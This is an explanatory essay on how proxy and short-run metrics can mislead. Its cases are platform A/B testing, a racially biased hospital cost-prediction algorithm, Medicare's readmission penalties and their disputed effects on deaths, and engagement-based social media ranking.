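Large online platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting no more than a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop. Their standard problem was to use a week-long test of a new ranking algorithm to forecast how many people would use the platform each day six months later.

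The participants largely agreed that reversals like the one in CAST are rare online. The long-run effect of a change usually has the same sign as the short-run effect, and they thought published work gives the opposite impression because reversals make better stories. They named three areas where reversals are more common:

- Changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content. In tests at Facebook and YouTube, for example, demoting clickbait and similar material reduced use at first and increased it later.
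- Aggressive attempts to make money in games, where revenue goes up and then players leave.
- Pricing tests for things like holiday lets. The best price for a night depends on how far away it is, and a short test covers only part of the time in which people can book it.

These are experienced people with access to private results, but they may have had few chances to see a reversal, because companies stop most tests within weeks and stop the ones that look bad soonest. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

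An effect can also grow or shrink a lot without changing sign. According to the participants, a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows the same kind of curve Google found for ads, about 15% of the eventual effect will be visible after one week, 28% after two weeks and 77% after nine.

### Simple forecasts and Netflix's 200 tests

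The participants struggled to find a better predictor of long-run effects than the short-run version of the metric they cared about, which is perhaps surprising given how much effort has gone into elaborate indices. A company that wants to raise viewing over the next year can often do about as well with viewing in the first two weeks, perhaps multiplied by a constant, as with an index. Managers also trust the simpler number more, because they can see why it moved. Short-run metrics work badly for rare events such as booking a holiday, for new products, and where a company can gain revenue now by annoying its users, as Bing could.

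Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked this kind of forecast at Netflix. The A/B tests compared 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of a metric to forecast its average over 63 days. The forecast and the actual average led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

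This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with about 79% of the two-month results. The figures for launches are more informative. If Netflix had launched every version with a significantly positive forecast, 79% of those launches would have had a significantly positive result at two months. It would have launched 65% of all the versions with such a result, and none that were significantly harmful.

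Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good changes, because Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the misses and could run up to four times as many. This assumes that the two-month result shows the true long-term effect, which it would not have done at Pandora. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the forecast, which makes the two more likely to agree. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an encouraging result over a longer period. In one company's experiment, after the first month, forecasts were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue.

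### Learning from past experiments

A company can estimate a surrogate index from its ordinary records, but many of the workshop's participants doubted that such an estimate could account for hidden differences between users. People with a lot of free time use a platform heavily both this week and six months from now, but that pattern is little help in predicting what would happen if the platform got a busy person to click more. The effect of ads on subscriptions estimated from Pandora's records even had the wrong sign.

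The participants preferred to learn from past experiments where possible. The obvious method is to plot the long-run effect of each experiment against its short-run effect and measure the slope, but this gives a biased answer when the true effects are small. Random assignment never produces two identical groups. If one group happens to get a few more keen users, it will have more clicks in the first week and more visits six months later, even if the change being tested does nothing. Across hundreds of such tests, these chance differences will produce a convincing upward slope even if none of the changes had any effect.

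Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. Analysts can demonstrate it with placebo experiments, in which they randomly reshuffle who counts as treated in existing data. There is then no real effect, but the slope still appears. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves and measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. Both halves have the same true effect, but their chance errors are unrelated. The same problem probably makes the Netflix figures look better than they should, since the forecasts and the two-month results came from the same users.

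Even a sound index can stop predicting long-run effects once teams design their products to raise it. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes changes that raised a proxy by 20% while the long-run metric barely moved. He illustrates the problem with the "like" button. People who like a song will probably come back to hear it, so likes are a reasonable sign of retention, but a bigger button produces more likes without improving the music. One of the workshop's participants gave a more blatant example. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

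A permanent product change raises another difficulty because it keeps affecting people after the test ends. A new ranking algorithm will directly influence what users see in month five, as well as influencing it through what they did in the first week. Strictly speaking, this violates surrogacy. GAIN was closer to the ideal case because much of what it did for people happened early.

For these reasons, the participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even a few can show whether an index forecasts well, but estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment for each measure in it, and most companies have too few. The experiments also need to resemble the change being evaluated, because an index learned from tests of notifications may be badly wrong about ranking. Spotify often uses an easier check, keeping a 10% holdout long enough to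 measure retention at, say, six weeks.

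## Hospitals in the United States: spending as a measure of need, and penalties for readmissions

The Job Corps forecasts were wrong because they missed much of what trainees would later earn. Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it predicts a proxy. This happened in American hospitals with software meant to find the patients who most needed help.

Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used algorithms of that time. Its data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015.

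### Equal spending, unequal illness

The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past bills but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for their other patients above the 55th percentile.

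The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and care for white patients cost $4,995. The industry judged these tools by how well they predicted costs, so a normal check would have found little wrong. But Obermeyer and colleagues also had medical records, and found that at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

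Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as trouble getting time off work or transport to a clinic, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices.

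Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $12,000, so an accurate forecast of spending gives them the same score. A Black patient with four conditions will cost $9,600 and may miss the cut-off. A better forecast would not help, because less is spent on Black patients with the same number of conditions.

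### Changing the predicted quantity

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm.

| Predicted quantity | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
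|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. These patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, so a manager who mainly wanted to cut costs might still prefer to predict spending.

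In a simulation from the same study, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the original cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but none of the retrained algorithms came close to removing it.

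Doctors had the final say over many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count may still understate Black patients' needs. The hospital also wants to know which patients extra nursing would help most, and those are not necessarily the sickest.

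The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a combination of health and spending. Under the old target, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced that difference by 84%, to 7,758.

Since then, researchers have made this kind of error easier to catch. A 2022 checklist, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, has developers check whether the quantity they predict is a fair proxy for patients' needs. The 2025 paper *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the biased target using the records of about 1,000 patients. It is less clear how much commercial products have changed, or how many hospitals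 and insurers still use scores trained on spending.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, stresses that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The exact figures may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the manufacturer's own results make it unlikely that the problem was limited to that centre.

### How Medicare penalises readmissions

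Medical records were enough to reveal the harm done by the algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. Researchers still disagree about whether Medicare's penalties for readmissions did any hidden harm.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In 2010 about one in six of its hospital patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Hospitals can prevent some of these readmissions by checking patients' medicines before they leave and arranging follow-up appointments. To encourage this, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began cutting payments to hospitals under the programme in October 2012.

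The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacements, and heart bypass surgery. For each condition it compares a hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect at an average hospital with similar patients. In its original form, the calculation was roughly:

penalty = Medicare's payments for the condition × (readmissions ÷ expected readmissions − 1)

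Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients for heart failure at $10,000 each. CMS expects 20 of them to be readmitted, but 22 are. Readmissions are 10% above the expected number, so the penalty is 10% of the $1 million in payments, or $100,000. That is $50,000 for each extra readmission, five times the price of an admission. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports a similar multiple for heart failure in its *Mandated report* (2018), and a multiple of over 20 for hip and knee replacements, where readmissions are rare.

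CMS adds up the penalties and caps the total at 3% of the hospital's base Medicare payments for inpatients. In 2018 it penalised 81% of hospitals, by $217,000 on average. A hospital can improve and still be penalised, because CMS compares it with the national average, which improves too.

### What happened to readmissions

Between 2010 and 2016, the readmission rate fell from 19.0% to 15.9% for heart attack patients and from 23.6% to 21.4% for heart failure patients. The rate across conditions without a penalty fell from 16.3% to 15.6%. After adjusting for how ill patients were, MedPAC found a drop of 2.8 percentage points for penalised conditions and 2.2 points for the others. It concluded that the programme had contributed to the decline but could not say how much.

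Part of the adjusted decline may come from changes in how hospitals record diagnoses, known as coding. Analysts judge how ill patients are partly from these records. If hospitals list more of each patient's illnesses, their patients look sicker and the adjusted readmission rate falls, even if just as many people come back. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which changes in coding account for half to two-thirds of the drop that followed the programme's announcement. MedPAC gives coding a smaller role, noting that unadjusted rates, which don't depend on how many illnesses a hospital lists, also fell faster for penalised conditions.

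Hospitals can also keep a patient in a bed for observation without formally admitting them. These stays don't count as readmissions under the penalty. If 20 out of 100 patients come back and the hospital admits 16 of them and keeps four under observation, its official readmission rate is 16%.

When MedPAC counted observation stays as returns, the drop in the return rate for penalised conditions shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.7. When it added emergency visits, the share of patients who came back for some kind of hospital care had risen by 0.3 points. However, observation and emergency visits grew about as much for conditions without a penalty, and among people who had not recently been in hospital. MedPAC therefore attributes most of the growth to causes other than the penalties, such as Medicare's auditors beginning to challenge payments for short admissions in 2010.

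Sabbatini and colleagues noticed that observation stays had also replaced many first admissions, which removed those patients from the readmission figures. When they added these patients back, using a sample of 8.9 million hospital stays, the fall in readmissions for the three original conditions shrank from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66. There was no longer any sign that these conditions had improved more than others.

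Hospitals were not necessarily dodging the penalty deliberately. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (2023) found that after the penalties began, observation stays grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for penalised conditions. Even so, the official figures may greatly overstate how many people the programme kept out of hospital.

Emergency and observation visits, which don't count as readmissions under the penalty program, are still common. Between 2015 and 2023, they made up 27% of all returns within 30 days at one hospital network in Milwaukee (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*).

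### The dispute over deaths

A more serious worry is that the penalty caused deaths. Emergency doctors who know that a readmission can cost the hospital money might send home someone who needs to be admitted. If that patient dies at home, the hospital's readmission rate does not rise.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018), Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues looked for such deaths in the records of 8.3 million hospital stays. They divided the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods: two before the programme was announced, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. The table shows the change from each period to the next, in percentage points, in the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge.

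| Condition | Between the two early periods | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

For heart failure, the last increase was 0.25 percentage points larger than the early one, or about one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. For pneumonia, the difference was 0.40 points, or one in 250. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted as inpatients, which fits the concern about emergency doctors. Wadhera and colleagues said more research was needed to tell whether the programme was responsible.

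*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) tracked monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014. If the programme was causing deaths, the trend should have bent upwards in April 2010, just after the announcement, or in October 2012, when the penalties began. Readmissions turned sharply downwards after the announcement, but the trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. Deaths after heart failure and pneumonia had already been rising for years before the programme.

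The same deaths could produce both results. Suppose the death rate stays at 8.0% throughout the first 30-month period and then rises by 0.1 points every six months. The averages for the four periods are 8.0%, 8.3%, 8.8% and 9.3%, so the changes between them are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 points. The increase seems to speed up after the announcement, although it began two and a half years earlier and its pace never changed. Wadhera's heart failure figures closely resemble this pattern.

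The pneumonia figures are harder to dismiss. They fit a steady rise that began around the time of the announcement, but the monthly data show no upturn then. The two teams may disagree because they adjusted for patients' illnesses differently.

Khera's results do not rule out harm either. The monthly rise in heart failure deaths was 0.004 points before the announcement and 0.010 points after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But at the top of the margin of error, the faster rise would have added an average of about 0.22 points over the next 30 months, as much as Wadhera and colleagues found for that period.

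The results also depend on where people die. If a patient who would once have died in hospital on the tenth day now goes to a hospice on the sixth and dies there on the tenth, deaths after discharge go up even though the patient died no sooner. Counting from the day of admission avoids this problem. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties. Khera and colleagues and MedPAC both added deaths in hospital to those in the 30 days after discharge, and found that adjusted death rates fell for all three conditions.

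The adjustment matters here because MedPAC's unadjusted death rate for heart failure rose. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016 as hospitals treated more mild cases without admitting them. The remaining patients were probably sicker, so a larger share would have died even with the same care. If the recorded diagnoses miss some of this extra illness, the adjusted figures will show harm that did not happen. The adjustment will overcorrect, and could hide real harm, if hospitals were simply listing more diagnoses. MedPAC thinks much of the extra illness was real, partly because more patients needed intensive care and fewer were well enough to go straight home.

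MedPAC also compared hospitals and found that those that cut heart failure readmissions the most tended to cut deaths slightly more too, though the correlation was close to zero (0.066). This is some evidence against the idea that hospitals cut readmissions mainly by turning away people who needed care. But well-run hospitals may improve on both measures, which could hide harm at badly run ones.

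In a later study reported by The Hospitalist, researchers examined the suspected cause directly and concluded that the programme had not done harm by leading hospitals to send high-risk patients to emergency departments and observation units when they should have admitted them.

A large rise in deaths looks unlikely, but a small rise among patients with heart failure or pneumonia is still possible. The CAST trial could show that two heart drugs were killing people because doctors had given the drugs to a randomly chosen group of patients. Congress, however, applied the penalties to most American hospitals at once, which left no comparable hospitals without them. Researchers are looking for a change in death rates of a few tenths of a percentage point, in years when auditors, hospices and admission practices were also changing who was in hospital and where people died. If Congress had introduced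 the penalties in randomly chosen regions first, their effect on deaths would probably be much clearer.

### Balancing measures and adjustment for poverty

In health care, a balancing measure is one that managers watch to see whether improving something else does harm. It resembles a guardrail metric but need not have a set limit. Khera and colleagues describe mortality as the balancing measure for readmissions.

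Medicare pays hospitals partly according to their death rates through a separate scheme, the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. This withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to performance on several measures. MedPAC noted in 2018 that the penalties for readmissions were large compared with those for deaths. Strong incentives on one task can draw effort away from others. MedPAC proposed a single programme that would balance readmissions and deaths. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the two programmes are still separate.

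The official death rate is also an imperfect check on the readmission rate, because it covers the 30 days after admission, while the readmission rate covers the 30 days after discharge. If a patient leaves after a week and dies 28 days later, the death is not counted, although the hospital had a financial reason to avoid readmitting the patient throughout those 28 days.

CMS has another measure that counts the days patients spend back in hospital, including time in emergency departments and under observation. It would catch much of what the readmission rate misses. However, it belongs to a programme that penalises hospitals for failing to report data, not for poor results.

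Poor patients return to hospital more often, sometimes for reasons a hospital can't control, so the original penalties fell heavily on hospitals that served them. But adjusting the readmission rates themselves for poverty could hide worse care for poor people. MedPAC suggested publishing the rates without that adjustment and changing only the standard for the penalty. Congress adopted a version of this idea, and since October 2018 CMS has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

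A hospital with 5% more readmissions than expected for a condition pays no penalty for that condition if the typical hospital in its group has 6% more than expected. A hospital with the same result in a richer area, where the typical hospital has 2% fewer than expected, does pay a penalty.

### The rules in 2026

The penalties remain in force, and in July 2026 CMS decided to extend them to readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will first get two years of confidential reports estimating what they would owe. Sepsis will affect their payments from the 2030 fiscal year, which begins in October 2029. The reports give hospitals time to prepare, but there will be no comparison group because the new penalty will again start everywhere at once.

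CMS is also widening the group of patients it counts. The original measure left out people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members. HealthLeaders reported in August 2025 that CMS was going ahead with plans to include them in the readmission calculations, and the 2026 rule also adds them to the death rates. The change to the death rates will not affect hospitals' payments under the purchasing programme until fiscal year 2032.

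## Social media feeds: engagement, retention and what users say they value

Social media companies rank posts much as the hospital algorithm ranked patients by their likely cost. Their software predicts how a user will respond to each post and puts the posts with the most promising predictions at the top of the feed. Most large platforms mainly predict engagement, meaning user actions the platform can count, such as clicking, commenting or watching a video to the end.

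### How ranking works

For each post a user might see, the software estimates the chance of several actions. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Some weights are negative, such as the one for hiding a post. The full formula often has hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on a workshop with specialists from seven platforms and on published and leaked company documents.

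Suppose the software is choosing between a friend's holiday photo and an article about immigration. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| | Holiday photo | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a long comment | 1% | 4% |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 2 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 30 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 |

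With the same predictions, the photo ranks first under the lower weight and the article ranks first under the higher one. Companies want to pick the weights that keep people coming back for years. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding those weights would take many large, long experiments, so a platform can test only a few combinations.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook had a commercial reason to change its weights. Users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less, according to internal documents that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company also gave users' welfare as a reason, citing academic research that suggested people benefit from interacting with friends online and may feel worse after scrolling passively. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would give priority to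 posts that started conversations. Stray (2020) concludes in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that Facebook's new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was a proxy for well-being.

Staff had little more than a month to decide how meaningful each interaction was. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments, which has more to do with keeping Facebook supplied with posts than with anyone's well-being. Metz gives the resulting scale for early 2018:

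| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five or so different words, whatever its tone, so a long insult from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points.

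The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. According to an internal note from 2019, it increased daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed, though it reduced daily use on Android phones in India. But the company accepted some losses for the sake of the wider policy. Stray quotes Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, telling investors that related changes to video had reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

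Other documents described by Metz suggest that MSI also rewarded hostility. In November 2018 an employee found that links to BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern for 13 other publishers. According to a research note from April 2019, political parties in several European countries complained that they now had to post far more negative material to reach people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

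This evidence is limited because the analysis of publishers shows a correlation, and parties may like to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents. But a formula that gives 30 points for an argument and one for a like does reward provocation, and Facebook later changed it in ways that suggest its staff agreed. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that the ranking had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in 2020 decided to reduce it to zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

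In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to check whether the new MSI ranking improved well-being. It compared users who had the ranking with a group it had kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were of similar size, a survey that large should have detected an average effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary).

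But like other experiments that randomly assign individual users, this one could not detect harm that reached both groups. If a Polish party starts posting more attacks, users on the old ranking who follow it will see more of them too.

### Clickbait after a month and after two years

Many platforms also score the quality of posts, using human raters or software trained on their judgements. They might give low scores to clickbait, whose headlines promise more than the content delivers, or to websites that exist mainly to show ads. Platforms give these scores some weight in the ranking, which usually reduces engagement at first.

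Facebook measured the loss by giving a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. An analyst who stopped the test after a month would have concluded that Facebook's defences against clickbait were reducing user activity.

YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

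In a third test, described by Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook began sending some users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. They had probably learned that notifications were now worth opening, much as Google's users learned to trust better ads. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People worked harder to finish the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Kohavi's team had expected the accidental fault to have the same effects.

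The public evidence on the Facebook and YouTube tests is thin. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues report only the direction of the result. The YouTube figures come from a company executive quoted in a business book. Reversals like these are probably rare in general, but the participants in the August 2026 workshop named changes to content quality as one exception.

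### Why people come back

Clickbait disappoints people and eventually drives them away, so a company that wants long-term retention, meaning that users are still coming back after a given time, has a reason to remove it. However, *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that reducing abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship often lowers retention. A company that used retention as a guardrail, as Bing used sessions per user, would demote misleading headlines but might well keep the hate speech.

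Like Pandora's listeners, social media users may keep using an app they dislike, in their case because their friends arrange everything there. To learn more, researchers have to ask users what they want or find out what happens when they leave the app.

### Asking users about each post

Behaviour alone suggests that people prefer feeds ranked by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

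*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement ranking with what people say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

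Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's tweets were also 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and the political ones made readers feel worse about the other side.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's own feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. People who get the political posts they ask for may therefore see less of what their opponents think. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets seemed to avoid this, although the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

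People may rate tweets by what they think they ought to want, and rating 20 in a row is tiring. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method and a more representative sample. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

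Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook had similarly favored comments five years earlier. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their behavioral data came from only 149 people.

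### Four weeks without Facebook

Ratings of single posts can't show whether someone would be better off without the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) tested this by paying people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

The researchers recruited 2,743 users and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account, an amount economists call willingness to accept. The procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly, because the payment on offer does not depend on their answer. Suppose a woman would leave for $60 but asks for $100. If the offer turns out to be $80, she gets nothing, even though she would have gladly taken $80.

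About 61% of the participants asked for less than $102 to leave. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive $102 for leaving, and the others served as a control group. Over 90% of those paid to leave did so, which freed up an hour a day on average. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

People who left Facebook for the study scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, which combined survey questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and similar feelings. That is enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. Allcott and colleagues estimated that this was 25% to 40% of the typical effect of psychological interventions such as therapy and self-help. Answers to short daily text messages also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. About 80% of the group agreed that leaving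 had been good for them, and several weeks after the study they were using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the control group. But they knew less about the news.

The prices people had asked for suggest a very different conclusion. After adjusting the sample to resemble Facebook's American users, the median was $100 and the mean was $180. The usual way to value a free service is to multiply the mean by the number of users:

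$180 × 172 million users = about $31 billion for four weeks

By this measure Facebook is very valuable to its users, yet people who gave it up felt slightly better. People may misjudge what Facebook does for them. After four weeks away, the price they asked to stay off it for another four weeks was up to 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, so they had either learned something about its value to them or lost the habit of using it. But cutting the total by 14% would still leave almost $27 billion.

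Both measures may also be accurate but measure different things. A survey of feelings leaves out much of what people care about, such as keeping up with the news or with a cousin abroad, and someone might reasonably accept a little more anxiety in exchange. However, Allcott and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could easily shift the prices people named, and poorer people may accept less money for giving up something they value just as much. The survey should count for more if welfare is felt experience, and the prices should count for more if welfare means getting what one wants and people know what they are giving up.

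Allcott and colleagues also tested whether Facebook was better for active users, who comment on their friends' posts, than for people who only scroll, and found little evidence that it was. This weakens the case for treating interactions as a proxy for well-being. However, the experiment included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and left out those who wanted the most money to leave. It also tested only what happens when one person leaves while nearly all their friends stay.

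### Wishing that nobody had the app

A student who quits TikTok alone can no longer follow what her friends are talking about. If they all quit together, she would miss much less. Part of the money she would ask for to quit alone is therefore compensation for being left out, which happens only because other people use TikTok.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with American college students in summer 2023. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Users first named a price for giving up the app alone for four weeks, then a price for giving it up if the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to do the same. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and having everyone in the study quit, themselves included, and the researchers worked out how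 much they would pay or want to be paid for everyone to quit.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

We can use these figures to estimate the cost of being left out. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 for a world without it. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79, so she keeps using the app and TikTok counts her as a loyal user. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked students why they still used an app they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

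To check whether the students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with 272 users of map apps, which people can give up without missing what their friends are doing. Those students still wanted a large payment to accept everyone losing their maps.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the general pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would rather live in a world without Instagram. The researchers promised to carry out a mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. This was unlikely, because the survey company's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at these colleges. Students in the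 Instagram experiment nevertheless put the chance at around 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less.

This suggests companies that judge themselves by retention can raise it either by making their app more useful or by making life worse for people who don't have it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the changes platforms have already made, quality scores have the best evidence. In the long tests at Facebook and YouTube, which compared random groups of users, demoting poor material eventually increased use. Quality scores are therefore good for business and probably good for users, but they work only on the kinds of low quality that a company decides to score.

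Surveys about individual posts are also common, and five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop used them. Typical questions are whether a post was worth your time or whether you want to see more like it. Few people answer, so platforms have to use software to predict everyone else's answers. On one platform, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. On a five-point scale, most choose 4 or 5.

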